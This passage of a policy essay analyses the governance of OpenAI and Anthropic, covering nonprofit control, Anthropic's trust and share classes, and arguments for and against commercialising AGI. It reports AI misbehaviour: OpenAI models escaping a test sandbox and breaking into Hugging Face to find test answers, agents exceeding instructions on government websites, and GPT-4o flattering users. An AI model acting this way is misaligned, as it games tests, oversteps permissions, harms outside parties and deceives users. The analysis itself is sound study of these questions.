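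Robert Weissman, co-president of the campaign group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in October 2025, because there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit", The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. He seems to have overlooked November 2023, when the nonprofit tried to impose its values, though its defeat supports his argument. A veto can also work without being used. If staff expect the committee to reject a risky release, they may fix the problem first, and outsiders will see only approvals. But outsiders would also see only approvals if the committee approved everything without reading it. Not For Private Gain therefore expressed hope that the attorneys general would require the committee to record its reasons whenever it made an important decision.

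Not For Private Gain also raises the possibility that the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, in which case their right to appoint its board would chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special rights of this kind while trying to fend off a takeover bid from Musk. The same legal power could therefore protect either the mission or the management from investors, depending on who holds it.

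In a confrontation with the company today, the Foundation might do better by using its veto than the old board did by dismissing the chief executive. If the committee delayed a model by two months, employees would keep their jobs, shares and chief executive, so they would have less reason to revolt. The attorneys general could also take the committee's side in court. But OpenAI now has far more investors and far larger bills, and a delay just before a listing could be extremely expensive. An expert quoted by Fortune said that if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable price, it would not be surprising for OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to change the October 2025 agreement. If they agreed, the Foundation could lose some of its powers before it had used them.

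### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic designed its mission body before it had much of a business. Its paper *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whose job is to help the company's directors balance shareholders' returns against the public benefit when the consequences reach far beyond Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes five classes of share. Anthropic completed the sale on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026), so the following arrangement is now in force.

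| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
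| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

With 50.1% of the votes, the founders win any general vote, including the one that fills three of the seven board seats. The trust fills the other four, though one of its choices needs an additional approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The founders therefore can't choose a majority of the directors, but they, not the trust, decide other matters put to a general vote. Public shareholders can't choose a board majority either, and they would lose a general vote even if they all opposed the founders.

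Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and that the F share would keep its 50.1% even if they gave away 98%. Anthropic cannot dilute the F share by issuing more stock. If most of the founders cannot agree how to use it, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide. The F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

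The trust has been slow to use its power to appoint directors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said the trust was due to elect three of the board's then five directors by November 2024. Kingston found that its appointees became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May and that his seat was still empty in early October. This left the trust without a majority, with three of the six directors, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

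If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model that autumn and the other three had not, Amodei could have broken the tie. He could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, because the rule didn't apply where he had a conflict of interest, but a tied vote would not have dismissed him anyway. The trust could have prevented this by filling the empty seat. The vacancy left it without control of the board for months, without any change to the rules.

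It is less clear whether the trust has a veto of its own. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, described a trust that could block important decisions on unpublished terms. Days later, the registration statement stated that the trustees had no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The trustees advise the company and choose directors, who can then vote against a decision. Under the certificate in force in early October, the trust was also entitled to advance notice of some actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. That is a weaker power than the OpenAI Foundation's right to halt a release.

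The trust is much more independent than the Foundation. Its members have no stake in Anthropic and form a separate body from the board. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other members are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat is empty. Anthropic's executives chose the first trustees, but the trustees now choose their successors for one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its current members have more experience running institutions than testing AI models, so they probably rely on other people's technical judgement.

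#### Who can overrule the trust

Shareholders' power to override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has changed as the company has grown. The trust's lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. They called this a "failsafe", and the majority it required would rise over time. According to Longterm Wiki, an older version of Anthropic's certificate, from November 2025, offered two ways to do this, one that depended on 75% of the founders' voting stock and another that required 85% of all voting power.

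loops found that by October 2026 the certificate no longer let other shareholders override the trust. Anthropic could turn the trust's share into an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. loops inferred that any way to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Another unpublished contract, the voting agreement, might have limited whom the trust could appoint.

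Anthropic's new share classes moved the power to overrule the trust to insiders. On Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, the founders, who vote through their F share, can't overrule the trust alone but can if the employees, who vote through Class E, join them. Public shareholders can't do it without the founders, and Amazon and Google have no votes. Mowshowitz expects the trust to be in charge of Anthropic once enough founders have left for the F share to lapse.

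This partly answers the main concern in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which was that investors could change the trust whenever it got in their way. That now looks much harder. But the people who can overrule the trust are Anthropic's founders and staff, who have a legal procedure for doing so. OpenAI's chief executive and his staff defeated its board in November 2023 without such a procedure, by threatening to leave.

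There is a good argument for some kind of override. The trustees choose their own successors, and no voter or shareholder can remove them for being foolish. If they began to harm the company for no good reason, somebody would need to stop them. In a Harvard paper on bodies of this kind, which Fortune described, Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's, although it has not removed the tension between mission and profit. The difference they point to is that investors could end the trust with a large enough majority. Fortune described the rules that way in June, before the new classes existed.

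Requiring the employees' support also protects the trust. If Amodei wanted to remove trustees who had objected to a dangerous model, he would have to persuade the people who built it. Many of them joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and they might refuse. But most also own shares, which would lose value if the company held back its best product. Their vote might depend on whether the trustees had explained themselves, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

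Suppliers could put pressure on the trust without holding any votes. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2023, but its computing power and job offers were enough to put pressure on the board. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, and both also provide computing power. Zinner points out that suppliers have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay, though there is no sign that they have used these contracts to influence it. Anthropic has promised to spend about $70.7 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026, mostly on computing. If the trust's directors stopped sales of a major model, Anthropic would still have to pay those bills. Money from the share sale would cover them for a while, so Anthropic is probably better able to survive a pause now than it was a year ago. The trust has had no known public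 conflict with Anthropic's management, so this has not been tested.

### Whether legal structure has changed what the companies do

Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, asked in November 2026 whether these structures affect how the companies behave. Her study for the AI Now Institute describes the structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, compares the companies' practices with their missions, and considers how outsiders might enforce those missions. Because OpenAI's structure has changed, she can also compare the organisation at different times.

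She finds that the three companies are organised differently but converge on commercial goals. All accept that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, but they end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to their need to keep raising money, whatever their certificates require. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

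The events of November 2023 fit this explanation well, since OpenAI's board lost to people who could take away the company's staff and computers. The word "any" is probably too strong, because OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 must have cost it something. But the company can pause for its own reasons, including fear of a lawsuit or new laws, so the pause is not evidence that the nonprofit was in control.

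Three companies are also too few to separate the effect of legal structure from that of their other differences. Google is much older and richer than OpenAI and Anthropic and can pay for AI out of its advertising profits. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they wanted a more cautious company, so if it behaves more cautiously, the founders' views may explain this better than the trust does. Comparing OpenAI with its earlier self avoids some of these problems, but its size changed as well as its structure. It was a small laboratory when it was purely a nonprofit and one of the most valuable companies in the world when it became a public benefit corporation.

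Similar behaviour is also hard to interpret. If all three companies release a risky model in the same month, it may be because their structures are useless, because they thought their models were safe, or because they saw no point in waiting once a rival had gone ahead. Studying only leading AI companies also creates a selection problem, since a company whose mission body had held it back for years might no longer be among them.

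Even a comparison of two companies can refute a sweeping claim. The claim that legal control by a nonprofit is enough to resist investors is hard to reconcile with November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman and reinstated him within days under pressure from investors and employees. But the comparison can't show that structure makes no difference, especially if a mission body matters only in a rare emergency. To test that, a researcher would need decisions in which safety and revenue clearly conflicted, and records of what the mission body knew, what it asked for and whether the company obeyed. Those records would be more informative than another year of product launches, but the companies would have to release them.

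## The case for letting a developer commercialise AGI

Lévesque blames the need to raise money for pulling all three companies towards commercial goals. People who would let a developer commercialise AGI start from the same need, but they think it justifies selling. Their argument has five premises:

1. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, costs more to build than donors will give.
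2. Investors will supply the money, but only for a return.
3. A developer that cares about the mission must stay at the frontier to affect how AGI turns out.
4. Selling models early spreads the benefits and reveals the risks while they are still small.
5. Users get most of the value of an innovation, and sellers get little of it.

Someone could agree that AGI costs too much for donors to fund and still doubt that selling models early makes anyone safer, so each premise needs its own test.

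### More money than donors give

When Altman and Brockman planned OpenAI in 2015, they hoped to raise $100 million. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't, according to an email that OpenAI later published. The nonprofit raised $137 million in cash. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also gave it computing credits and discounts that OpenAI valued at a little over $100 million, bringing the total to about $240 million.

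Anthropic's share sale of 19 November 2026 raised about 340 times as much. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). Anthropic sold roughly 956 million of them, raising about $79 billion before fees, and existing shareholders sold the rest. The sale broke the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June.

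Anthropic needs money on this scale mainly for computers. It has signed contracts that oblige it to spend $900.9 billion by 2045, and it expects $451.6 billion of that to fall due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). In the first twelve months it owes about $194 million a day, a rate that would have used up OpenAI's cash gifts in 17 hours. That year's bill is about 12% of the roughly $590 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2024, by the Giving USA Foundation's estimate.

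People inside the field underestimated these costs. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI has published, Sutskever said he thought OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise around $10 billion in total, and Anthropic now owes seven times that amount in a single year.

A laboratory that sold nothing would probably still need most of the money that commercial developers spend, because so far most of it has gone on research rather than on serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and $2.4 billion on computing for customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

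A harder objection to answer is that the frontier is expensive only because rivals keep advancing it. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A laboratory on a donor's budget could therefore probably build a model about as good as the best one from a few years earlier. Whether that would be good enough depends on the third premise.

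Anthropic has also spent little of its investors' money. Shortly before the share sale, Mowshowitz counted $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand, and noted that Anthropic had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. It lost $104 billion on paper in the first nine months (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*), but much of that was a one-off charge. Customers were covering its costs, with revenue reaching $17.0 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

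A nonprofit may also charge customers, so these figures are stronger evidence for selling models than for selling shares. But investors funded Anthropic when it had few customers, and suppliers would probably not sign long contracts with a developer that had no cash. Rijo reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term deals in the third quarter, at a much higher price than it pays under multi-year ones. Even with the proceeds of the share sale, the cash Mowshowitz counted would cover less than half of what Anthropic owes by the end of 2030.

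### Debt, public money and capped returns

Lenders are one alternative to shareholders. A lender gets interest but no vote and no share of the profits, so a nonprofit can borrow without taking on owners, as American universities and hospitals often do. But a lender gains nothing extra if AGI is a huge success and may lose everything if the developer fails. Lenders therefore want safe borrowers, and AI developers are not very safe. Most of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June the company had about $10.8 billion of signed business still to come, little more than 1% of what it has since agreed to spend.

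Anthropic had borrowed only $6.2 billion by the time of its share sale, and Ortutay notes that borrowing has become more expensive for the whole industry. Much larger loans are possible if someone richer guarantees them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a separate company that borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, with the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteeing $29 billion of the debt. A nonprofit with a similar guarantor could presumably do the same.

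A developer that borrowed money instead of selling shares would still have to sell something to repay the loan. Debt might even make a voluntary pause harder, because interest is due whether or not a model is on sale, whereas a company can skip a dividend. Anyone who wants a developer to be free to stop has a reason to prefer shareholders to lenders, provided the shareholders can't dismiss the directors.

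Governments could afford to pay for AGI. The Apollo programme cost the United States about $260 billion in 2020 dollars, which is less than Anthropic's obligations to 2030 but comparable in scale. A government can also wait indefinitely for a return, or do without one. But no government is known to have offered a nonprofit laboratory money on this scale, and one that did would probably want control of the result, perhaps including military use. That would be public ownership rather than nonprofit control.

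Investors have also accepted capped returns. Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI with its return capped, so the second premise does not require an unlimited return. In December 2024, OpenAI said that investors would not keep accepting caps at the scale of funding it then needed. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that some had already invested on the condition that OpenAI repay them if it did not change its structure within two years.

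That is good evidence of what those investors wanted, but weaker evidence of what they would have refused. An investor who can buy ordinary shares in one AI company has little reason to accept capped shares in another. A cap on every developer would remove that option. Some investors would then invest outside AI, but nobody knows how many.

### Staying at the frontier

In a message of 25 May 2015, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Three years later, OpenAI's Charter turned this idea into the principle that OpenAI had to be at the leading edge of AI capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

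This argument has persisted through OpenAI's changes in structure. According to OpenAI's account in TechCrunch, Musk told his colleagues when he left that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor. In October 2025, OpenAI's Jason Kwon defended the recapitalisation by saying that capital could determine whether "you are driving a lot of this technological change" or are just one of the companies involved, according to *Writeup of OpenAI Forum event with Jason Kwon and Joshua Achiam* (2025).

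Some evidence suggests that a leading developer can influence the others. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stricter precautions to more capable models. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic may not have been the only influence, but its rivals would probably have paid less attention to the same idea from a university.

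Restraint by one company has achieved little. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the rush to build chatbots began anyway.

One objection is that every developer can make this argument. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, some of their employees left to found a more cautious alternative to OpenAI, and Musk started xAI in 2023 because he trusted none of them. Each founder may have been sincere, but the result was four competitors instead of one. If believing you are more careful than your rivals justifies racing them, then nearly every developer is justified in racing, because hardly any think they are the reckless one.

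The objection is right about the danger, but the premise doesn't quite justify racing in all circumstances. Suppose there are two developers, and each believes it is the more careful. Each might estimate the chance of disaster like this:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We go slowly** | 4% | 15% |
| **We race** | 8% | 12% |

It is better to race if the rival races, because 12% is less than 15%, and to go slowly if the rival does. Both developers want the 4%, and they end up at 12% only if neither trusts the other to hold back. A developer that really believed the third premise would therefore work hard on an agreement that each side could check.

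Profit can change this. Suppose a developer values the extra profit from racing ahead of a slow rival as much as cutting the risk by five percentage points. Racing against a slow rival then counts as a 3% risk instead of 8%, which is better than the 4% from both going slowly. Each developer now races whatever the other does, and both face a 12% risk. So the third premise, which supporters use to justify commerce, is safest to rely on when profit doesn't tempt the developer much.

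Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits the first version of the example reasonably well. Ortutay reports that Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz reads the company's registration statement to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to do AI research. This is consistent with a company that would honour an agreement if there were one, but also with a company that had decided to race and wanted a respectable reason. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI would be better evidence of good faith if OpenAI ever had to keep it.

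### Selling models early

OpenAI's main argument for gradual release, given in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), is that a developer can learn from each of a series of weaker systems, while governments and the public have time to adjust and make rules. A developer that worked in secret and then released AGI all at once would have only one chance to get everything right. OpenAI added that the balance of benefits and risks might shift one day, because releases could help criminals or speed up an unsafe race, and that it would then change its plans.

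Early release spreads some of the benefits. More than 300 million people a week were using ChatGPT by December 2024, most of them for free. OpenAI wrote that products had let it begin delivering the benefits promised in its mission without waiting for AGI. Altman also sees wide access as a protection against concentrated power. He argued in June 2026 that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

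By its own account, OpenAI built its first product in 2020 because it needed to show investors that the technology could earn money. Although it didn't start selling to learn about safety, it did learn how much safety in the real world differed from what it had expected in the laboratory. OpenAI had worried mostly about political disinformation. In a 2022 paper on misuse, its staff reported that people had used GPT-3 for a much wider range of bad purposes, including spam for dubious medical products.

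An episode from April 2025 supports both sides. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people absurdly, praising bad business plans and even decisions to stop taking medication. OpenAI had not caught the problem in its own tests, but users posted examples, and the company began withdrawing the update within three days. A developer that never released anything might not have noticed the problem for months.

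But OpenAI also admitted that some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, and that it had released it partly because users in a trial liked it. People enjoy flattery, so in this case the market rewarded the fault. Withdrawing a popular product is difficult too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o altogether that August, users protested so strongly that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. The same month, the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. When a product has hundreds of millions of users, even a rare fault can do terrible harm before anyone corrects it.

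Gradual release works best for faults, such as flattery, that show up in ordinary use and get worse slowly. It may work less well for a model that can break into computer systems by itself, because the first serious failure could be very large, and what people learned from chatbots might not have warned them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, after the company had been selling models for six years. Two months later, Ortutay reports, Amodei warned that within months AI could be capable of releasing a swarm of agents that took over the internet. If gradual release had given everyone enough time to adapt, he would have had less reason to ask for a slowdown.

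A defender can answer that people took the warning seriously because they had used the products. That is plausible, and the world might be much worse prepared if only a few laboratories knew what AI could do. But the answer will be weaker if developers start to improve their models much faster than they release them, because each model on sale could then be a poor guide to the next. According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in November that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

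Gradual release doesn't require a company either. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four stages during 2019 and charged nothing for it. Providing access would cost far more today, since serving Anthropic's customers takes billions of dollars of computing a year, but a nonprofit could charge fees to cover that.

### How much of the value users get

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total gain from their innovations. The rest goes to other people, mostly through lower prices. If that held for AGI, a developer could profit from it while nearly all of the gain went to everyone else.

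A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can take the gain as profit by barely lowering its price, but if competitors copy it, the price falls with the cost and customers get the gain. Nordhaus applied a model of this to American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, as NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) explains. He estimated that innovators captured about 7% of the gain in the first year as profit above the normal return on investment and risk, and that this extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired and rivals caught up.

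To see how 7% becomes 2.2%, take an innovation that saves society $100 a year forever, and assume a discount rate of 9% a year (chosen here to reproduce his result). The savings are worth 100 / 0.09, or about $1,111, today. The innovator's profit starts at $7 a year but shrinks by 20% annually, so after discounting it is worth 7 / (0.09 + 0.20), or about $24, which is 2.2% of $1,111.

The figure is an average, and individual cases differ widely. Users get nearly all of the benefit of weather forecasting because nobody owns the knowledge behind it, but a drug company with a strong patent may keep a large part of the benefit of its drug. AI models currently look closer to weather forecasting, because several companies sell similar ones and customers can switch easily. If one developer got far ahead, it could keep a larger share.

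Nordhaus also applied his method to the technology boom of the late 1990s. Shares in computer, software and telecommunications companies had risen by about $6 trillion, which made sense only if those companies could keep around 90% of the gains. At the rates he had measured, they could expect about $400 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. By the same arithmetic, if that were 2.2% of the gains from its work, the total would be about $80 trillion, or roughly two-thirds of the world's annual output. Investors may expect gains that large, they may expect Anthropic to keep a far larger share than past innovators did, or they may be paying too much, as they did in 1999.

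Nordhaus divided the gains between innovators and everybody else, so even if his percentage holds, it doesn't distinguish people who own capital from people who live on wages. That distinction mattered less in the past, because new machines usually still needed workers, and wages rose as the economy grew. AGI, by OpenAI's definition, could do most of the work itself.

Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. AGI raises output to 300, but workers receive only 30 because machines can now do most jobs. The developer might keep 2.2% of the extra 200, which is about 4. Nordhaus would be right about the developer's share, but workers would still lose half their income, because nearly everything would go to the owners of the computers, the land and the companies using AGI. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according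 to Kahn, so the "users" in the fifth premise are often employers.

The economist Pascual Restrepo works through a more careful version in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). In his model, AGI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing. As computing grows, machines take over every task that would otherwise hold back growth, and a person's wage settles at the cost of the computing that could replace them. Labour's share of income falls towards zero. Workers need not become poor, since a 1% share of an economy a hundred times larger is worth more than a 60% share of today's, but people who own nothing would have very little bargaining power.

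*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that automation could remove a limit on inequality. When owners build more factories today, they need more workers to run them, which raises wages and lowers profits. If machines can run the factories, this limit disappears, and whoever saves the most or invests the best keeps getting richer relative to everyone else.

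These forecasts are about machines that can do nearly everything, and they fail if some essential work still needs people. Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest links. If AI made software almost free but hospitals still needed nurses, nurses might become much better paid. So the fifth premise, which is meant to justify selling AGI, is probably sound for AI that leaves important jobs to people and weakest for AGI itself.

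Selling shares could offset some of this by making more people owners. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy part of Anthropic, and Nick Bostrom's open global investment model would extend that chance to people around the world. But investors already valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when the public could first buy shares, and people without savings can't buy any.

### What follows if all five premises hold

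If the doubts about the frontier, early release and wages are all mistaken, a developer should be free to charge for its models and promise investors a return, because it could not do its work otherwise. That would be enough to reject OpenAI's 2015 arrangement, under which it had nothing to sell and no investors. But the argument's premises are about where the money comes from and who gains from the product, so they don't determine how much an investor may eventually receive or who chooses the directors.

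Companies have already raised capital without giving investors control. Even *Not For Private Gain* describes OpenAI's 2019 structure as a way to raise capital while keeping investors' interests subordinate to the mission. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now raise money from investors who can't choose a majority of the directors.

Investors do care about control. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who advises on such deals, told Transformer that removing the nonprofit's control would make OpenAI considerably more valuable to them. Buyers of Anthropic's shares may have accepted their weak position because they expect the founders to make them money, and might have paid less if they had expected the trust's directors to halt sales. So a developer that keeps control away from shareholders may raise somewhat less. To justify shareholder control, a supporter would have to show that raising less would stop the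 developer from competing at the frontier, which didn't happen to Anthropic. To justify unlimited returns, the supporter would have to show that investors would refuse even a very high cap, including one that applied to every developer.

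## The case against letting a developer commercialise AGI

Investors who can't choose a developer's directors still expect a return. Opponents of commercialising AGI think this expectation does harm by itself, because some of the most important decisions about AGI will be choices between earning money and protecting strangers. Their case rests on four claims:

1. The worst harms of AGI would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders.
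2. Investors' claims change what a developer does when caution is costly.
3. Commercial rivalry shortens the time for safety work.
4. Private ownership of AGI would give its owners more power than the law could later take back.

Even if all four claims are true, each supports nonprofit control only if the problem it describes would be smaller at a developer with no owners.

### Who pays for a disaster

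Suppose a release would earn a developer $10 billion but has a 1% chance of causing an accident that costs other people $5 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so on average the release leaves the world $40 billion worse off.

The developer's calculation is different because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a firm worth $200 billion caused the accident, its shareholders would lose $200 billion and the victims would bear the other $4.8 trillion. The firm's expected loss is only $2 billion, so it gains $8 billion on average by going ahead.

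| Whose loss | Most they can lose | Expected loss | Average result of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $5 trillion | $50 billion | −$40 billion |
| A firm worth $1.75 trillion | $1.75 trillion | $17.5 billion | −$7.5 billion |
| A firm worth $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 0 |
| A firm worth $200 billion | $200 billion | $2 billion | +$8 billion |

The second row uses roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of trading. On these numbers, if an accident were certain to destroy the company, the largest developers would already have enough to lose that they would do better to hold the model back, and a smaller rival would be the bigger danger. But victims would have to prove which model caused the damage and, in most cases, that the developer had been careless. If they had only an even chance of succeeding, the largest firm's expected loss would fall to $8.75 billion,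 and it too would gain by releasing.

Steven Shavell, a law and economics scholar, called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. It applies to charities as well as companies. A charity with $1 billion that cared only about its own budget would expect to lose just $10 million. But the law requires a charity's directors to care about more than the budget, and if they take a purpose such as the benefit of humanity seriously, they will count the full $50 billion. A nonprofit's liability is no greater than a company's, so its advantage here is in what its directors are supposed to value.

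Lawmakers can also make companies count more of the loss without changing who owns them. American law has required nuclear operators to carry insurance since 1957, and since 1975 it has also made them share the cost of a serious accident through a common fund. Together, the insurance and the fund now cover about $16 billion per accident, or about 0.3% of the loss in the example. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts set AI developers' damages for smaller accidents according to the disaster that might have happened. If the release also had a 50% chance of causing a minor accident, damages of $100 billion for that accident would make the developer bear the whole expected loss. No court has awarded damages close to that for this reason, and a jury might refuse to.

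### What developers have done when caution was costly

Critics who think investors have changed OpenAI's behaviour often point to how it has treated its safety teams. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to Superalignment, a team that studied how to control AI more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, days after its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team that October, its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 and, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, its Preparedness team by July 2026.

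Leike's complaint is the most directly related to profit, because a computer that is serving customers can't run a safety experiment at the same time. But a nonprofit laboratory would also have to ration its computers, perhaps more strictly. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, said he was leaving mainly to be more independent and to publish more freely. OpenAI said it was spreading Superalignment's work across its other research teams, so closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. The closures are decent evidence that safety teams had a weak position inside OpenAI, but without a nonprofit laboratory of similar size for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of this was due to investors.

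The intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is more alarming but less informative about profit. Fortune dates it to 9–13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in an environment it had tried to isolate, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that the models had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days earlier without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

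Hugging Face had not agreed to any of this, so the episode supports the claim that outsiders bear the risk. But OpenAI wasn't selling anything at the time, so a ban on selling AGI would not have prevented the attack. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A charity with models this capable would also want to know whether they could hack, and might run the same test.

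Commercial pressure could still have made OpenAI rush its tests. OpenAI acknowledged that the stricter security controls it introduced afterwards came "at the cost of research velocity", but its account doesn't establish whether haste caused the original failure.

OpenAI's pause that September is evidence on the other side. It stopped training its latest models as reports of misbehaving agents mounted, including some agents that had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents copied freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*).

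Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause was a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. According to the same report, Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models by six weeks. Anthropic said that no safety incident had caused the delay.

So companies with investors do sometimes give up time for safety, but these pauses may also have been good for shareholders. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and another break-in could easily have hurt it more than losing 11 days of training. It was also short of computing power. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had raised the idea of a joint pause with rivals while OpenAI was turning away new subscribers to its $200 plan. If training and customers were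 competing for the same computers, pausing training was probably less of a sacrifice than usual.

Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence of restraint, since it was longer and didn't follow a scandal, but outsiders can't see what it cost. A real test of the second premise would be a delay that clearly both protected the public and lost shareholders money.

### Amoral drift

An economic theory predicts that companies will gradually stop making such sacrifices. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales named this process "amoral drift" in 2017. They were writing about listed companies, where a bidder can buy control by offering shareholders more than the market price.

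Suppose a million people each own one share in a company that refuses a profitable but harmful business. A bidder offers them $10 a share above the market price and plans to take up that business. Each shareholder would give up $30 to prevent the harm if the decision were theirs alone. But each might have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding the outcome, so refusing the offer is worth about 3 cents to them and costs them $10, and nearly everyone sells. Directors who expect this and want to keep their jobs take up the harmful business before anyone makes a bid.

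*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, modifies the theory and applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had protected their directors from shareholders, and neither had yet listed its shares. The chapter argues that the threat came instead from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who also have large claims on future profits.

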